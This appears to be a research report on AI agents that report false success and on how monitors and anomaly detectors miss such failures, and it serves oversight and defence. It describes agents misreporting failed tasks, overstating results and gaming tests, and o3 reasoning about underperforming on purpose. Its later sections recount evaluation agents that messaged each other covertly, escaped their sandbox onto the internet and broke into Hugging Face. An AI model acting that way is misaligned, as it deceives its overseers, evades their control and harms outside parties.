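An agent can also fail a task and report success in its closing message. Advani studied these false successes in 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, which tests agents on airline, retail and telecom customer service. The benchmark's grader marked 1,730 of the runs as failures, and Advani sorted these by matching fixed word patterns in the closing messages. A message counted as a false success if it contained a phrase such as "has been processed" and no admission of failure. It counted as an honest failure if it only admitted failure or handed the customer over to a human. The rest counted as ambiguous. A human checked 200 of the labels and found 91.5% correct.

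False successes made up 45 to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains, according to the paper's results (its introduction gives 44 to 52%). Most runs passed, so false successes were roughly one in ten of all runs. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, but in the failed runs that Advani inspected, the reasoning contained arguments that the requested action should have worked and no check of whether it had.

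In telecom, only 3% of failures were false successes. The airline and retail domains are "single-control", meaning that only the agent can change the database. Telecom is "dual-control", so the simulated customer can also act and can verify the state independently. Advani hypothesizes that agents make fewer false claims when somebody can check them. These results can't confirm this, because telecom was the only dual-control domain, supplied just 15 false successes, and differed from the others in more than one way. For instance, agents passed 89% of the telecom runs, against 78% in the other two domains. A proper test would give agents the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

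Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and music apps. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their language. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail". The other two produced 1,879 failed runs with an explicit claim, and in 75.8% of these the agent wrote "success". The paper's counts also imply that about seven in ten success messages from these two designs were false. Many of the agents had read data from the apps but changed nothing. The models were old, such as GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-3, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents.

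### Why model judges missed the false claims

Developers often ask a second model to judge whether a run succeeded. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tau2-bench with several prompts. Advani measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

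Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. Among failed runs, three of the judges rated those with phrases such as "successfully" as more complete than those in which the agent admitted failure, for example by saying "I'm unable to process this refund". The difference was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably only part of the explanation, because when Advani removed the closing message, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.58 to 0.64, which is still poor. Some of the judges' apparent errors may also have been correct, if tau2-bench inherited faulty tasks from its predecessor and marked successful agents as failing.

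The AppWorld result is much weaker evidence against judges. Their best AUROC there was 0.54, but the test set contained only failed runs, half with a false claim and half with an honest one. The judges had to say whether the agent completed its task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored about 0.5.

Advani recommends a cheaper alternative, a simple statistical classifier trained on the words in past transcripts. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that were absent from its training data, and it needs about a millisecond per run. The paper also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. That comparison appears to be unfair. For any check,

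recall = precision × share flagged / share of runs that are false successes.

The formula implies that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's, given their reported precision of 50% and 58%. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of all runs can find no more than 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on this share, so it is a better basis for comparison, and it still favours the classifier, which scored 0.83 to the judge's 0.64. But the classifier learns the vocabulary of one domain, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani suggests using it to choose runs for human review, and checking the state of the environment directly when the stakes are high.

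### Research agents' manuscripts and files

A scientific manuscript is much longer than a closing message, so it has more room to mention what went wrong. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether research agents report such problems in their manuscripts. Their dataset, AutoResearchEval, contains 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. For most tasks, an agent is told what was known before the paper and what question remained open, but not the paper's results. It then has to plan a study, run it, write it up and review its own work. Eight combinations of a model and its surrounding program attempted each task once, for a total of 800 runs.

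A judging agent compared each manuscript with the code, logs and data from its run. In 72% of runs, the code did not match the method described in the manuscript. In 61%, the manuscript contained claims that could not be traced to anything the agent had run, and in 78%, the manuscript overstated results or concealed negative ones. The rate of invented results varied more between models. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 by Qwen3.7-Max.

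The most common failure, in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent found a critical flaw when reviewing its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. One agent compared a simple method for forecasting the energy demand of buildings with a neural network and found the simple method 22.4% more accurate, but the network had barely learned anything. The agent wrote in its review section that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", yet the abstract still opened with the 22.4%. The set-up didn't require the agent to act on its review. Fei and colleagues point out that the surrounding program could reject a manuscript until the agent had changed either the result or the claim.

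These percentages are uncertain because the judging agent makes mistakes. Fei and colleagues compared it with human experts on 50 runs. It found 81% of the failures that the experts had marked, and 85% of its own findings were correct. Its accuracy on other runs may be lower, because the experts had refined the categories on the same 50 runs. Fei and colleagues give no accuracy for individual kinds of failure, and they have less confidence in the group that includes the unheeded self-review. Still, the error would have to be very large for a failure reported in 660 of 800 runs to be rare.

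Access to the files probably helped the judge. A single call to a model that saw only the transcript found 64% of the failures. But the judging agent also had a detailed rubric and could run code, so the files may account for only part of the difference.

### Eight weeks in one production system

In everyday use, agents usually have no grader with the right answer, as they do in a benchmark, so a false report can stand until somebody doubts it. Wu recorded 22 silent failures between April and June 2026 in the personal assistant system that had turned an error page into news of a platform crisis. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Most of these tests and checks kept passing while the failures went on.

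The owner discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that never arrived. Tests found almost none, partly by definition, since a failure caught by a test would not have been silent. A retrospective review of 15 incidents is more informative. The checks in place at the time could not have fully caught any of them beforehand, though the checks Wu added afterwards would block 13 from happening again in at least a partly similar form. In 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of cause.

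Several of the failures involved status reports that made the system appear to work better than it did. When the model call behind a weekly review failed, a fallback program filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it. In another case, 67 checks passed for months because a mismatched data field name made them run empty code. The longest failure, a backup that did not work for 60 days, was hard to diagnose because the operating system had also blocked the diagnostic tools. The tools returned nothing, and the owner's procedure recorded the empty output as normal.

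Wu argues that these mechanisms will recur in other systems that run unattended for long periods, but does not claim that they will recur at the same rates. That seems right, because the mechanisms are ordinary software faults and are not specific to one person's assistant. The 70% depends on an owner who read the output closely and set aside half an hour a week to do so. In a company whose agents answer thousands of customers, nobody reads every message, although a customer who never receives a refund may well complain. The durations are probably too short as well, because the record includes only failures that somebody found and finished investigating. Wu and an AI assistant ran the system together and also classified the incidents, with no independent check. The study shows that a system can pass thousands of tests and still have serious failures, but it does not show how often this happens.

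### Mistake or deception

A false report is a mistake if the agent lacked the correct information or failed to use it, and deceptive if the agent had that information and misreported it to mislead. The closing message can be the same in both cases, and a benchmark that compares it with the database will count them the same way.

The transcript can show whether the agent had received information that contradicted its claim. Deception is unlikely if it had not, but even if it had, the false claim could still be a mistake. GPT-5 had received the customer's real membership status before it called her a Gold member, but it may have given too much weight to her repeated assertions. Kimi-K2-Thinking told another tau-bench customer that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. left at 5 p.m., although it had worked out the right time in its reasoning. The agent had nothing to gain from giving the wrong time,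 so this looks like a mistake.

A purpose stated in a model's reasoning is stronger evidence. Kirgis and colleagues quote a test in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Its score would have been the same if it had never considered underperforming, so only the written reasoning shows that it did. But the absence of such a plan from the reasoning does not prove honesty, because a model may not write down everything that influences it. Anthropic's July claims about what Claude believed had a similar weakness.

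It also matters whether the agent disclosed the truth somewhere else. In AutoResearchEval, an agent that had to search for a good design for a quantum error-correcting code submitted a program that returned a stored answer, with the real search switched off by default. A comment in the program openly described this and explained how to switch the search on. The agent had still gamed the test, but the comment is evidence that it wasn't trying to hide this, whereas the output alone looks like an attempt to fool the grader. The agent's retraction in the energy forecast manuscript is similar evidence, though a reader who saw only the abstract would be misled whatever the agent intended.

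Experiments can reveal more about why an agent made a false claim than a single transcript can. A researcher can rerun the agent many times from just before the claim, changing one thing. If the claim disappears when the contradicting tool result is easier to notice, the agent had probably overlooked it. If it disappears only when the agent learns that someone will check the database, that suggests deception. The low rate of false success in telecom is consistent with either oversight or deception. Agents may have claimed less because the customer could check, or they may have made false claims that the customer corrected before the conversation ended. Advani classified only the closing messages, so counting false claims earlier in those conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

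## Why anomaly detectors miss failures

Thousands of tests missed the silent failures in Wu's assistant system, mostly because nobody had thought to check for their causes. An anomaly detector doesn't need anyone to name a failure in advance, because it learns what an agent's runs normally look like and flags those that differ. It also uses little enough compute to check every run. But it misses many failures because many failed runs are not unusual.

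### How a detector scores a run

A detector starts with a set of reference runs and estimates a probability distribution p from them. Each new run, described by its features x, then receives the score

s(x) = −log p(x),

and the detector flags the run if the score is above a threshold. The less probable the run, the higher its score.

Suppose a shop's refund agent has 1,000 reference runs, and it looks up the order first in all of them. It then checks the refund policy and pays in 700 runs, checks the policy and refuses in 290, and transfers the customer to a human in 10. If each sequence's score is the negative natural logarithm of its frequency, the three sequences score 0.36, 1.24 and 4.61. A threshold of 4 flags every transfer, although a transfer may have been the right decision. A sequence that never occurs in the reference runs would have an infinite score, so practical detectors reserve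 a little probability for unseen sequences. These sequences still score high.

Many features are numbers, such as the length of a run. If each feature j independently follows a bell curve with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ, then

−log p(x) = ½ Σⱼ ((xⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)² + constant.

The score then depends only on how many standard deviations the run is from the average. Some detectors use such a distance directly, without calculating probabilities.

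The designer of an anomaly detector chooses which features of a run to measure. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses 16, including the number of steps and tool calls, the time taken and the tokens consumed. Other detectors check for loops or unfamiliar sequences of tools. Some convert the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. A feature that nobody measures cannot make a run look unusual. If the refund agent's detector does not measure the amount paid, a refund of 900 instead of 90 does not change the score.

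None of these detectors needs examples of failure. Unsupervised detectors learn from unlabelled runs, and one-class detectors learn from runs that the developer believes to be good. A supervised detector, such as Advani's classifier for false success, instead learns to tell good runs from failed ones using runs that people have labelled. It can recognise a failure however common it is, but it may miss kinds of failure that its labels don't include.

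### Unusual and wrong are different properties

A developer wants to know how likely a run is to be wrong, given its features. By Bayes' theorem,

P(wrong | x) = π · p_wrong(x) / p(x),

where π is the share of all runs that fail and p_wrong(x) is the probability of x among the failed ones. An unsupervised detector estimates only p(x). A low p(x) is evidence of failure only if x is more probable among failed runs than among runs in general. A customer who writes to the refund agent in Latin produces a very unusual run, but the agent may handle the request perfectly.

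A wrong run can also have a high p(x). Suppose the shop fits its detector to everyday traffic, and the agent forgets to subtract a discount in a third of its refunds. About 23% of all runs then contain this error. These runs score about 1.5, while a correct transfer to a human scores 4.6, so the detector flags the transfer and passes the overpayments.

Using only successful runs as the reference helps if the grader can recognise success. Suppose that in 20 of the 1,000 approved runs the agent paid without checking the policy, and each refund happened to be due. Paying without a check now has a probability of 2% and a score of 3.9, just below the threshold. The detector would have flagged it if the reference had excluded those 20 runs. Cao and colleagues found corrupt successes, which show that such contamination is likely wherever graders look only at the outcome.

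In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) added failed runs to the reference sets of two detectors to test how much contamination matters. When failures made up 30% of the set, the AUROC of a detector based on text embeddings fell from 0.86 to 0.75. A detector based on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes before each action, stayed at about 0.85. The text detector averages over whole runs, so every failed run shifts its average for normal behavior. Failed runs affect the activation detector less because it averages over steps, and most steps in a failed run are ordinary.

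Sometimes every part of a run is ordinary and only the combination is wrong. Suppose half of all customers are entitled to a refund and half of all runs end in one. A detector that treats these features as independent gives each combination a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even a refund to a customer who is not entitled to one, which a correct agent would never pay. Modelling the features jointly solves the problem for two features but becomes difficult for many. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, so a reference set of 1,000 runs will also lack most of the correct combinations.

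Some detectors add up evidence over a run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM, a classical method that keeps a running total of how surprising the steps have been and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. This can catch a series of slightly odd steps, but not a harmful combination of steps that are each normal.

Omissions are harder to detect because the record contains no wrong action to score. Suppose the refund agent has to email a confirmation after each payment and fails to send one. A detector that adds up the surprise of the individual steps,

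Σₜ −log p(aₜ),

gives the incomplete run a lower score than the complete one, because no term is negative and one is missing. Counting steps can reveal an omission if correct runs all have a similar length. A rule that every payment needs an email would catch it reliably, but then somebody has to think of the rule, which is what the detector was supposed to make unnecessary.

Finally, a detector can learn to accept a failure. Suppose the shop refits its detector each week to the previous week's runs. In the first week, the agent starts paying without checking the policy in 0.5% of runs, and that share doubles every week. In the second and third weeks the fault scores 5.3 and 4.6, and the detector flags it. In the fourth week the fault scores 3.9 and the detector stops flagging it, although it now occurs in 4% of runs. Training can cause this kind of growth when the grader rewards the shortcut.

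Keeping an old reference can also make a detector less accurate. When Naagarajan and Streif changed how their agent chose its words and actions, the AUROC of a detector with the old reference fell from 0.82 to 0.79. Refitting the detector to successful runs of the changed agent recovered nearly all of the loss. A developer could run both versions, since a fault that the updated detector now classifies as normal would still stand out against the old reference.

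### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. A detector that catches 99% of bad runs and flags only 1% of good ones would flag about 1,410 good runs and probably all six bad ones, so only 0.4% of the flagged runs would be bad. At half an hour per transcript, a reviewer would need about 700 hours to check them all.

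The general formula is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is recall, f is the false-positive rate (the share of good runs that the detector flags) and π is the failure rate. When π is much smaller than f, precision is approximately rπ/f. Improving recall from 99% to 100% then makes almost no difference to precision, whereas a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate makes precision almost ten times as high.

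Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. A detector that catches all 20 can flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms long before that point. He assumed these rates, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values.

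The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, at the cost of recall. How much recall it costs depends on how the scores of good and bad runs overlap. Suppose that both follow bell curves with the same spread. For a detector to have 99% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the two averages must be 4.65 standard deviations apart. With the same 141,006 runs, raising the threshold then has these effects:

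| Good runs flagged | False alarms | Recall | Bad runs found, of 6 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 99% | 5.9 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 94% | 5.6 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 82% | 4.9 | 26% |
| 0.001% | 1.4 | 65% | 3.9 | 73% |

At the highest threshold, a reviewer has only five or six transcripts to read, but about two of the six bad runs are not among them. This matters a great deal when a single run can be an incident by itself, as two of the six were.

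Real detectors for agents are much weaker than this imaginary one. The best combination of signals that Naagarajan and Streif tested found 63% of failures when it flagged 10% of good runs, and 58% when it flagged 5%. Its precision in the test was about 98%, but only because 87% of the test runs had failed. The setting that flags 10% of good runs would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people read first, not to replace their review.

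Accuracy, the share of all runs that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure when failures are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would classify about 99.996% of the 141,006 runs correctly.

### Three studies of agent runs

Pathak and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, recorded runs from two multi-agent systems, one that answered questions about the stock market and one that researched and wrote texts. They varied the users' questions, the instructions and the language models, and labelled the resulting runs, but did not insert failures themselves. The paper lists 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous runs in the stock market data, which makes 4,725. Its stated total, 4,275, appears to have two digits swapped.

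On these data, XGBoost, a supervised method, found 97% of the anomalies with almost 100% precision. SVDD, a one-class method that draws a boundary around the normal runs, found 96% with 98% precision. The unsupervised method, which groups similar runs, found 95%, but its precision was only 83%. On the smaller set of 894 research and writing runs, SVDD's precision was 87.5%.

These scores overstate how well the detectors find silent failures. The researchers labelled a run as anomalous if it departed from the path an expert expected, recorded an error, or called any agent or tool more than once. The detectors' features included the total number of steps and the number of different steps, so they could largely detect repeated calls from these counts. Runs with a recorded error are not silent failures in the usual sense. The labels also left out answers that lacked something the user had asked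 for, although Pathak and colleagues list these among the silent failures that matter.

The high share of anomalous runs in the test data also raises SVDD's precision. SVDD's reported scores imply that it flagged about 3% of normal runs. If only 1% of runs were anomalous, its precision would fall from 98% to about 23%.

XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the stock market test set, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed runs tended to follow short, wrong paths without loops or errors, so their features resembled those of normal runs. Labels did not solve this problem, since XGBoost, the supervised method, missed such runs too.

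In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted failures into agent runs. They took runs that a model had checked for sound reasoning, altered one step in each, and had a language model write a continuation consistent with the error. Some alterations introduced faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call. Others added pointless detours or made the agent continue when it should have stopped. The dataset pairs 31,742 altered runs with their originals, so exactly half the runs are anomalous.

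Liu and colleagues used a supervised detector, although they call the task anomaly detection. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on most of the labelled pairs. On the rest, it had a precision of 83% and a recall of 82%, compared with a recall of 69% without this training. It also identified the faulty step and roughly described the fault in 54% of cases, compared with 6% before training. This is good evidence that training on labelled errors helps a model find more errors of the same kinds.

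The results from Liu and colleagues are weaker evidence about natural failures. In one test, they kept all the runs in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment out of the training data. The detector still did well on those runs, but they contained the same kinds of inserted error as the training data, and none of these kinds consists simply of leaving out a required step. The reported precision is also too optimistic for everyday use, because half the runs were anomalous. The published figures imply that the detector flags about 17% of normal runs, so if 1% of runs failed, only about one flag in 20 would be correct.

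Naagarajan and Streif's study comes closest to testing omissions. They ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench. It failed in 596 of 660 runs. The failures arose naturally, and the study used the final state of the database to label each run a success or failure.

The researchers replayed these runs to find out how they had failed, checking at each point whether the correct actions could still produce the required database. In only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) did the agent do something that made this impossible. In the other 89%, which Naagarajan and Streif call omissions, the agent stopped or handed the customer over while the task was still achievable.

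They then compared how well several signals ranked the failed runs above the successful ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would give.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.55 |
| Unfamiliar sequences of tools | 0.62 |
| Transcript length | 0.64 |
| Loops and repeated text | 0.67 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Internal activations | 0.79 |

Counting the steps in a run gave a higher score than either of the detectors designed for agents, one of which looks for loops and the other for unfamiliar sequences. An agent that gives up early can fail without repeating itself. The loop detector's check for repeated tool calls found repetition in only 27% of failed runs, and in 14% of successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif tested their own versions of earlier methods, so the original systems might do somewhat better, but a loop detector would still miss failures that involve no loop.

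The activation detector performed best, but it did worse on failures with no visible sign. Its AUROC fell to 0.62 when the researchers left out every run with a tool error. It also requires access to the model's internal computations, which companies that use a closed model over the internet normally lack. The text detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when a different model played the customer, even though the agent's settings were unchanged.

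Omissions also make it hard to say where a run went wrong. Since no single action caused the failure, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up. On three sets of runs where most failures were omissions, always naming the last step was correct 67 to 96% of the time and beat every method they tested, so a tool can appear to locate failures without reading the transcript.

The 89% is not a general estimate of how often agents fail by omission. When GPT-4.1, a stronger model, was run on tau2-bench, 63% of its retail failures and 87% of its telecom failures included an action that made the goal unreachable. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also failed nine times in ten, which is too often for practical use. The study does establish that the best detector depends on how an agent fails, which a developer may not know when choosing one.

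### Cheap checks for failures without a name

Anomaly detectors can still be worth using, because most runs would otherwise go unchecked. Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector takes about a millisecond or less per run on an ordinary processor. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), an earlier paper by Advani, reports 32 milliseconds for a detector based on embeddings, compared with 556 to 734 for language-model judges. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88 to 0.94, close to the best judge's 0.95. The benchmarks were synthetic, so the speed is more likely to hold up in real use than the accuracy.

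One-class detectors also need few reference runs. In one test, Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector did about as well with five successful runs as with 21.

Even a mediocre detector whose flags are mostly false alarms can make human review more productive. Suppose the combined detector achieved the same 63% recall at a 10% false-positive rate on the 141,006 runs. Its roughly 14,100 flags would contain about 3.8 of the six bad runs, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random sample of the same size. Nobody has tested the detector on such runs, though, and security exercises differ greatly from customer service.

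The strongest reason to use an anomaly detector is that it can find failures nobody thought to look for. A scanner that searches for deleted tests will not report that a backup has stopped running, but an anomaly detector might, if backups normally leave a record and the detector counts those records. The developer still has to choose which features to measure, but choosing to count file operations takes less foresight than predicting every way they can fail.

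Naagarajan and Streif warn that someone could also use a detector to find failing runs and quietly drop them. They recommend keeping the detector's alerts in the audit trail, so that overseers can see if anyone removes them.

### The satellite readings of the ozone hole

In a popular account of the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, NASA's satellite had measured the hole for years, but its software discarded the low readings as errors. NASA supposedly found the readings only after British scientists, led by Joe Farman, published ground measurements in May 1985. The Lawrence Hall of Science's teaching text *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* repeats this account and says that scientists had told the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

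The NASA scientists who processed the data give a different account. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim asked NASA about the story and printed the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, wrote that the software flagged low readings rather than discarding them. It flagged any value below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of overhead ozone) because no reliable measurement had ever been that low. McPeters traced the myth to a television interview with a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing.

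According to Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, data processing was running about nine months late, so the team did not process the readings from October 1983 until the summer of 1984. Within hours, it noticed a sharp rise in flagged values over Antarctica. The scientists first suspected the ageing instrument. After ruling that out, they compared the satellite's values with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal amount of ozone, about 300 units. The station's values were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. New data from the station in October 1984 confirmed the satellite's readings. The team submitted a summary to a conference that December, five months before the British paper appeared, and presented its map of the hole in August 1985.

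Farman remembered it differently. In an interview quoted in a reader comment on Gavin Schmidt's article *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he said NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data but nobody was looking at the flags. Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team's work, so their account is not neutral either. But the conference summary makes it unlikely that the flags went unread until the British paper appeared. Schmidt, a climate scientist who used to tell the popular version himself, now blames poor communication between research groups more than the software.

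On this evidence, the detector worked. Existing models predicted an ozone loss of about 1% per decade, so nobody would have written a rule to look for a continent-sized hole. A few bad readings were normal among the instrument's roughly 50 million measurements a year, but the sudden increase in flags caught the team's attention. Developers of agents can likewise track the number of flags over time, which may reveal a new fault even if most flags are false alarms.

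But the flags could not show whether the atmosphere had changed or the instrument had failed. The method for calculating ozone used standard profiles covering 200 to 650 units and was unreliable for readings far outside that range. The scientists needed an independent measurement to judge the flagged values, and an error in that measurement delayed them for months.

NASA's ozone team had an earlier set of flags in 1978, when it was reprocessing satellite data from 1970 and 1971. Kleespies (2015), then a programmer on the team, recalls in *Discovering the ozone hole* that he plotted where the calculation had failed because the ozone values were unreasonably low, and found most of the failures over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion.

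## When an alert is raised and the failure still goes unaddressed

The people best placed to understand the warning in the 1978 plot saw it but couldn't interpret it. A check on an agent has four steps: a system records an event, a person or program flags the record, someone interprets the flag correctly, and someone acts on it.

A failure can go unaddressed because it isn't recorded, noticed, understood or acted on. If a refund agent's log leaves out the amounts paid, nobody can find an overpayment in it. Anthropic had transcripts of its models' break-ins for months before anyone flagged them. The owner of Wu's assistant system misread the lack of output from blocked diagnostic tools as normal. People who understand a warning may still decide to carry on.

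The chance that a failure gets a response is therefore a product:

P(response) = P(recorded) × P(flagged) × P(interpreted) × P(acted on),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If each is 90%, the result is 66%. A perfect detector would raise it only to 73%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

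According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents used this service to leave each other messages and to get onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using login details found online and previously unknown software flaws. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model did most of this. METR and Redwood Research counted about 700 agents that joined the attack.

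OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

### The sequence of warnings

OpenAI's report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
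| 27 June | A security monitor flagged scanning of the research network; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down the package service; an alert led responders to an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
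| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security monitor flagged unusual activity involving the package service's credentials | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs that day |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July |

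The agents' activity began before any of these warnings. The report's table of events starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote an arbitrary file to the package service, and dates the first message to 12 May. On 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face login it had found online to search for a missing file. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found evidence that agents had also taken over two user accounts that day and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to test them for weaknesses. He and others who reviewed the evidence found no sign that this attempt gained access. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

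The responses to the warnings failed at different steps. On 27 June the responders understood the mechanism well enough to describe it, but the run continued. On 5 July OpenAI acted, but only against the fault in one service. It revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route they had used and reported the flaw to the service's developer. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

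The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The alert was partly luck, because it concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July, there would have been no alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the break-in, since its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service.

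### What explains the delay

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, acknowledges weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs. It states that some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, whereas the report states only that they "could" have. OpenAI says this was because it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Monitors that read models' written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations.

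Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judges the monitoring inadequate because it didn't alert the researchers running the evaluation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had gone further in July, writing in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that OpenAI "just didn't look". The technical report shows that people had looked at least twice before the attack. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, then argued that a team had seen the board and decided not to intervene, stop work or tell its superiors. OpenAI's account supports the claim that the team did not act, but does not establish that it decided not to. His complaint that the report contains none of the employees' reasoning is stronger, because without that reasoning nobody outside OpenAI can say why the run continued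 on 27 June.

One possible explanation is that staff read the alerts as local technical problems. This fits 5 July well, because the visible symptom was an outage, and people who handle outages naturally look for what broke and repair it. It fits 27 June less well, because by then responders had connected the network scanning to agents that were exchanging messages.

The information was also split among teams. The May observers knew about the board and the internet access, the June responders knew about the board and the scanning, and the July leaders knew about the break-in. Anyone who knew all of this would have understood much better what was happening. OpenAI confirms that the May observation didn't reach the July leaders. The June finding apparently didn't reach them either, although it came from on-call response staff only eight days earlier.

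Stopping work also causes delays. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story, reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier that new models were not properly monitored during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. The emails show the executives' priorities but concerned monitoring in general, so they can't explain the decision of 27 June. Halting one run would have been a small disruption compared with what followed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release and was holding back its largest planned run.

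Hindsight makes all of these warnings look clearer than they were. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to scan things, so a reader who knows about the July attack will underestimate how ordinary a scan looked in June. Wiedermann-Moeller's argument that catching the May probing could have prevented the attack depends heavily on hindsight. But hindsight isn't needed to see that the agents were not supposed to communicate, or that an administrator-level break-in on 5 July was serious. A fair test would compare these alerts with all the others OpenAI received that spring and how it handled them, but OpenAI has not published that comparison.

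### Alarm fatigue and normalisation of deviance

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many alarms, most of them false or unimportant, to respond more slowly or stop responding. Much of the research comes from hospitals. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from monitors at 77 intensive-care beds. The researchers checked about 12,700 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. Nurses who ignore such alarms are usually right, so the habit is hard to break. Axelsson expected security staff to react to frequent false alarms in the same way.

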